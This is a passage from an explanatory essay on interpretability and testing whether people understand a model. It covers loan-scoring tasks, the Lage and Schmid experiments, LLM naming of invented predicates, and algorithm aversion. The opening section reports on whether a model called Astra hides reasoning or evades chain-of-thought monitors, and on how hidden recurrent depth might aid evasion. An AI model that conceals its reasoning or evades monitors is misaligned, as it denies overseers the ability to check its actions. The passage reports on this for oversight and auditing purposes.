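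OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. If it doesn't, Astra still has to write out longer reasoning where a monitor can see it. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. OpenAI also reports that Astra follows safety restrictions more often than its predecessor.

### Astra's computation depth

Shortly before the release, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said that under this design, part of Astra's reasoning was not in natural language. The report concerned *recurrent depth*, in which a model runs vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that this adds hidden computation between tokens, as extra layers would, but doesn't in itself remove the chain of thought.

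OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

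Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth may well have contributed to the loss of monitorability. They estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' depths.

It is also unclear how much a factor of two matters. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study in which a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would let the model handle tasks about six times as long. But the essay gives the exact number with little confidence and says repeated layers would probably help less than new ones. It also roughly estimates that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors would take six to eight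 times as many layers.

The essay also quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that the number of repetitions could be adjustable. If OpenAI can increase it after training, the depth it reports today is a poor guide to the depth it could use next year. An auditor should therefore ask for both the depth in current use and the greatest depth at which the model works well.

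## Testing whether people understand the finished model

Sokol and Vogt argue that a transparent model can still be incomprehensible to the people who work with it. An auditor can trace the model's intermediate variables, check their meanings and measure leakage without involving those people. The remaining step is to give them the model and ask them questions that have right answers.

Asking people which model they find clearer, as the study of fuzzy systems for classifying irises did, is not enough to test understanding, because their opinions can reflect something else. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports nearly 3,000 judgements by 390 people, who compared pairs of learned rules and said which was more plausible. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they preferred longer ones. An extra condition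 may make a rule more convincing, but the reader also has to check it.

### Three kinds of question

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used three tasks that suit almost any model. Here they are with the lender's points table, in which a total of 5 or more means high risk:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predict the output | One late payment, 80% of the limit in use, four-year-old account. What is the rating? | High risk (6 points) |
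| Verification: check a given output | Two late payments, 20% of the limit in use, 12-year-old account. The rating shown is "high risk". Does it follow from the table? | No (4 points) |
| Counterfactual: say what a change would do | Would the first applicant's rating change without the late payment? | Yes (4 points) |

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of tasks. Most people would guess that a late payment raises the risk, so they could answer many questions about the loan network without understanding it. A better question is how one late payment changes the ten-year customer's risk. In this network, the late payment lowers that risk, which people are unlikely to predict unless they have followed the calculation.

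A lender could run the whole test like this:

1. Recruit people who will actually use the model, such as loan officers, and randomly assign each of them to one version of it.
2. Explain the model and set a few practice questions. Record how many people fail these, since they will be using the model too.
3. Ask all three kinds of question about new cases, including some where common sense gives the wrong answer.
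4. Record the time taken and whether the answer was right.
5. Show people a mixture of cases that the model got right and wrong, without saying which is which, and ask for their own predictions.
6. Give another group only past cases and their outcomes, and ask them to predict the same new cases.

Step 5 is necessary because a verification question tests only whether an output follows from the model, and an output that does can still be wrong about the applicant. The pneumonia model's low risk rating for asthmatics followed from its own rule, so a doctor who checked only the arithmetic would have approved it.

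The comparison in step 6 comes from a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), the standard requires a learning system to be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study the data alone.

Small tests can easily miss a real difference. If each person answers one question, the lender needs about 200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Asking each person more questions reduces this number, but doubling the questions doesn't halve it, because someone who misreads the model once will probably misread it again.

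Time limits can also spoil the results. When Lage and colleagues tried them in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people rushed. The layout and colours of the page also affected speed and accuracy, so every version of a model should be shown with the same page design.

### What it costs to define a concept

In their main experiments, Lage and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and measured which features of the rule sets slowed people down. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules, and each question involved a new alien with new rules.

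Two of the six experiments tested newly defined concepts, which are intermediate variables with exact definitions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier version of the study that used only verification. Its example of such a concept is "windy", which means that the alien is coughing or checking the news. A rule could then be "if windy and weekend, spices" instead of "if weekend, and coughing or checking the news, spices". Narayanan and colleagues compare defining such a concept to naming the nodes of a neural network.

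Each rule set had four main lines and one, three or five of these concepts. Participants had to work out every concept to reach the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each experiment, but kept only those who got a full set of three practice questions right within two attempts and spent no more than five minutes on any question. This left 62 people in the recipe version and 55 in the medicine version. Each person answered 18 questions.

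The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added to correct answers, including results from the other four experiments. Each row gives the smaller of the two estimates first.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds | Statistically significant in |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 5.9 and 6.0 | both settings |
| Naming and defining the concepts on separate lines | 7.9 and 13.0 | both settings |
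| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 | one setting |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 and 2.4 | one setting |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 and 1.9 | neither setting |

(In the paper's tables, the larger estimates belong to the medicine setting, but parts of the text make sense only if they belong to recipes.)

Lage and colleagues expected names to save time because they make the rules shorter. Instead, people were about 8 and 13 seconds faster when the concepts had no names and their definitions were written out in longer lines. This may be because a longer line has everything in one place, while a reader who meets "windy" has to find its definition, decide whether it applies, remember the result and return to the rule.

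Each concept added the six seconds whether or not it had a name, and much of this time probably went into the extra reasoning each concept required.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 16% and 22% lower without concept names. If people were right 85% of the time with names, their accuracy would be about two or three percentage points lower without them. The experiments were too small to tell whether such a difference was real.

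So an intermediate variable can be clearly defined and still slow the reader down. It passes the permissive reading of full transparency, and people can use it correctly, but the designer should have a reason for including it. If a model uses a concept only once or twice, it may be better to write out the definition where the model uses it. When a name is needed, printing the definition beside each use might reduce searching, though Lage and colleagues did not test this.

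The experiments also tested named concepts under unusually unfavorable conditions. Each name appeared in only two places after its definition, and the next question brought new definitions, so participants had no time to learn what a name meant. A loan officer who sees "debt burden" fifty times a day will soon stop looking it up. The names were also unrelated to their definitions. When "windy" stands for coughing or checking the news, knowing its usual meaning doesn't help and may even be confusing.

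Tasks about aliens can't show whether people would notice a medically absurd rule or trust a model too much. Lage and colleagues leave such questions to later work. They also excluded about three fifths of the people they recruited, so their results describe people who could already follow the rules fairly well.

Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got fewer of them right. This matters for lending because refused applicants usually want to know what would change the decision. A lender that tests staff only on simulation could easily overestimate how well they can answer that question.

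### Concepts that a program invents

The concepts in these experiments came from people. Some learning programs create their own, and another group of researchers tested whether those help.

The programs come from *inductive logic programming*, which learns rules about relations from examples. A relation such as "father of" is a *predicate*. An *invented predicate* is a new relation that the learner defines because the predicates it started with would make the rules long or inadequate.

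Suppose a learner has to define "grandparent", given only who is whose father or mother. One method gives it templates, such as "P links X to Y if Q links X to Z and R links Z to Y". The learner tries known relations in place of Q and R. It can also add a new relation and search for rules that define it. Here are two programs for "grandparent" in words, both of which call it `p`.

Without an invented predicate, the program needs four rules:

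- `p` links X to Y if X is the father of Y's father.
- `p` links X to Y if X is the father of Y's mother.
- `p` links X to Y if X is the mother of Y's father.
- `p` links X to Y if X is the mother of Y's mother.

With an invented predicate, `p1`, it needs three:

- `p` links X to Y if `p1` links X to some person Z and also links Z to Y.
- `p1` links X to Y if X is Y's father.
- `p1` links X to Y if X is Y's mother.

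The invented predicate `p1` means "parent", but the program has no way to give it that name. Using `p1` saves only one rule here. It saves five for "great-grandparent", which otherwise needs a separate rule for each of the eight combinations of fathers and mothers.

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues showed such programs to 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language for writing such rules. Each student saw a family tree and programs for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether `p` holds between two given people.

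The researchers varied whether a program had an invented predicate, whether its basic relations were called `father` and `mother` or `q1` and `q2`, and whether students had to say what `p` meant before or after answering the seven questions. Programs that used `q1` and `q2` also had letters in place of people's names.

The invented predicate did not help in general. It seemed to help with "great-grandparent", where it shortens the program most, but only when the basic relations had meaningless names and students did the naming afterwards. In that condition, students answered about 1.6 more of the seven questions correctly with `p1` than without it, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.09). Each of the eight combinations of conditions had only about ten students, so the experiment could have missed fairly large effects.

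Meaningful names for the basic relations helped more consistently. Average scores were higher with `father` and `mother` for all four programs, though the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather".

Prior skill probably matters too. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered everything correctly, whichever names they saw. Testing the engineers who built a model would therefore reveal little about how well its users understand it.

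### Whether a name helps

Students who correctly named a program understood it better. Those who recognised "ancestor" answered 5.8 of the seven questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name. For the other three programs, the gap was between 1 and 1.5 questions.

But asking students to find a name first did not generally improve their answers. It seems more likely that understanding a program leads students to the right name than that looking for a name helps them understand the program. An auditor can ask users to name an unlabelled variable and treat a wrong name as a warning that they may not understand it.

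People can also answer questions fairly well with a wrong name in mind. More than half the students misnamed "grandfather", yet they answered 5.2 of its seven questions correctly on average. The wrong names for "grandparent" included "grandfather", which fits half the cases, so a few questions might not expose the mistake.

Later summaries of this experiment disagree. According to Lage and colleagues, intermediate predicates that people recognise can sometimes make simulation faster. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* says that meaningful names did not consistently reduce answer times, and concludes that the experiment did not confirm that intermediate concepts need to be meaningful.

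Neither summary quite fits what Schmid and colleagues reported. They report that meaningful names and invented predicates helped people answer correctly, but not that they helped people answer faster. More importantly, the invented predicate was called `p1` in every version, and the "meaningful names" were those of the basic relations, which are inputs. The experiment never compared `p1` with the same predicate named "parent".

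Magdalena's argument that intermediate variables help readers only if they mean something has therefore not been tested directly. Lage and colleagues gave their concepts names without useful meanings, and Schmid and colleagues didn't give theirs meaningful names. The obvious experiment would show `p1` to one group, `parent` to a second, the longer rules to a third, and a wrong name such as `ancestor` to a fourth.

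Muggleton and colleagues added an experiment that compared learning from examples with learning from rules. Participants couldn't work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after seeing the definition a program had learned. This is good evidence that people can use some machine-learned rules, and it meets Michie's standard for that concept. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of an invented predicate from the effect of having the rules at all.

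Learners don't name the predicates they invent, so *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used seven language models to suggest names. Each model suggested three names and selected one as the best, and four models then scored the results. For the unnamed relation in the "grandparent" rule, six of the seven models correctly suggested "parent".

In a set of rules about arithmetic, most models confused "is a divisor of" with "is divisible by", which reverses the relation. The panel of models also chose the wrong name, while 14 human judges chose the right one. But people were not always strict. In a larger set of family rules, "parent" got the highest total for the parent relation, but four of the 14 judges also gave "ancestor" full marks, and another four gave it half marks.

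The method failed on rules about chemical structures, the only set from a real scientific dataset. Gentili and colleagues had hidden nearly all the original names in these rules, which made the task unusually hard. They suggest that models may need training in the field, and they also acknowledge that the models may have seen the simpler examples before.

They asked people whether the names were correct, but not whether the names helped anyone use the rules. A fluent wrong name could do more harm than `p1`, because `p1` at least makes the reader check the definition. A designer who uses a language model to name variables should test each suggested name by looking for cases where it disagrees with the definition, such as a great-grandparent, who is an "ancestor" but not a "parent".

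### Whether people follow the model or catch its mistakes

Someone who can simulate a model may still use it badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (first presented in 2017, published in full in 2021) studied this with models that predict house prices, varying the number of inputs and whether people could see how the model combined them. Lage and colleagues report that people simulated black boxes and longer models less accurately, even after seeing many examples.

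Being able to simulate the model did not make people rely on it more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) notes that participants were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, transparent model than a complex black box. The paper adds that an overly complex explanation may give people only the illusion of understanding.

People can simulate a model or follow it without being able to catch its mistakes. The experts who found the fault in the pneumonia model could study the whole model, whereas a user is looking at a single case. It may be better to have specialists inspect the whole model before anyone uses it, and to show users only what helps with the case at hand.

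Bohlen and colleagues tested whether transparency reduces *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to rely on a model even when it predicts better than they do. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the time, the type of day and the weather. Everyone knew that an additive model was available and that its average error was 80 rentals. About half also saw a plot of how each of the model's six inputs affected the prediction.

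The experiment also varied how much control people had over the model's predictions. One group had to accept them unchanged or do without the model, another could adjust each one by up to 50 rentals, and a third could change them freely. Everyone made 20 predictions and could earn up to £5 for accuracy.

| | Chose to use the model | Average error (rentals) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the plots | 63.9% | 108.8 |
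| Did not see the plots | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Could adjust freely | no choice needed | 100.0 |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. Seeing the plots had no significant effect on this choice or on accuracy. A useful effect on choice remains possible, because the 95% interval runs from roughly −11 to +18 percentage points. People who saw the plots did have smaller average errors at every level of control, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that the study would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect.

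The plots may have had little chance to help. Participants saw them only once, before learning they would have to choose whether to use the model, and nobody tested whether participants understood the plots. A few simulation and counterfactual questions afterward would have shown whether the people who rejected the model had understood it.

Greater use of the model isn't always a good sign either. The model predicted better than most participants, so most of them would have done better in this experiment by following it. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions while making their own. Some users can evidently improve on a model's output, and they would score worse for doing so on a test that counted every departure from it as a failure.
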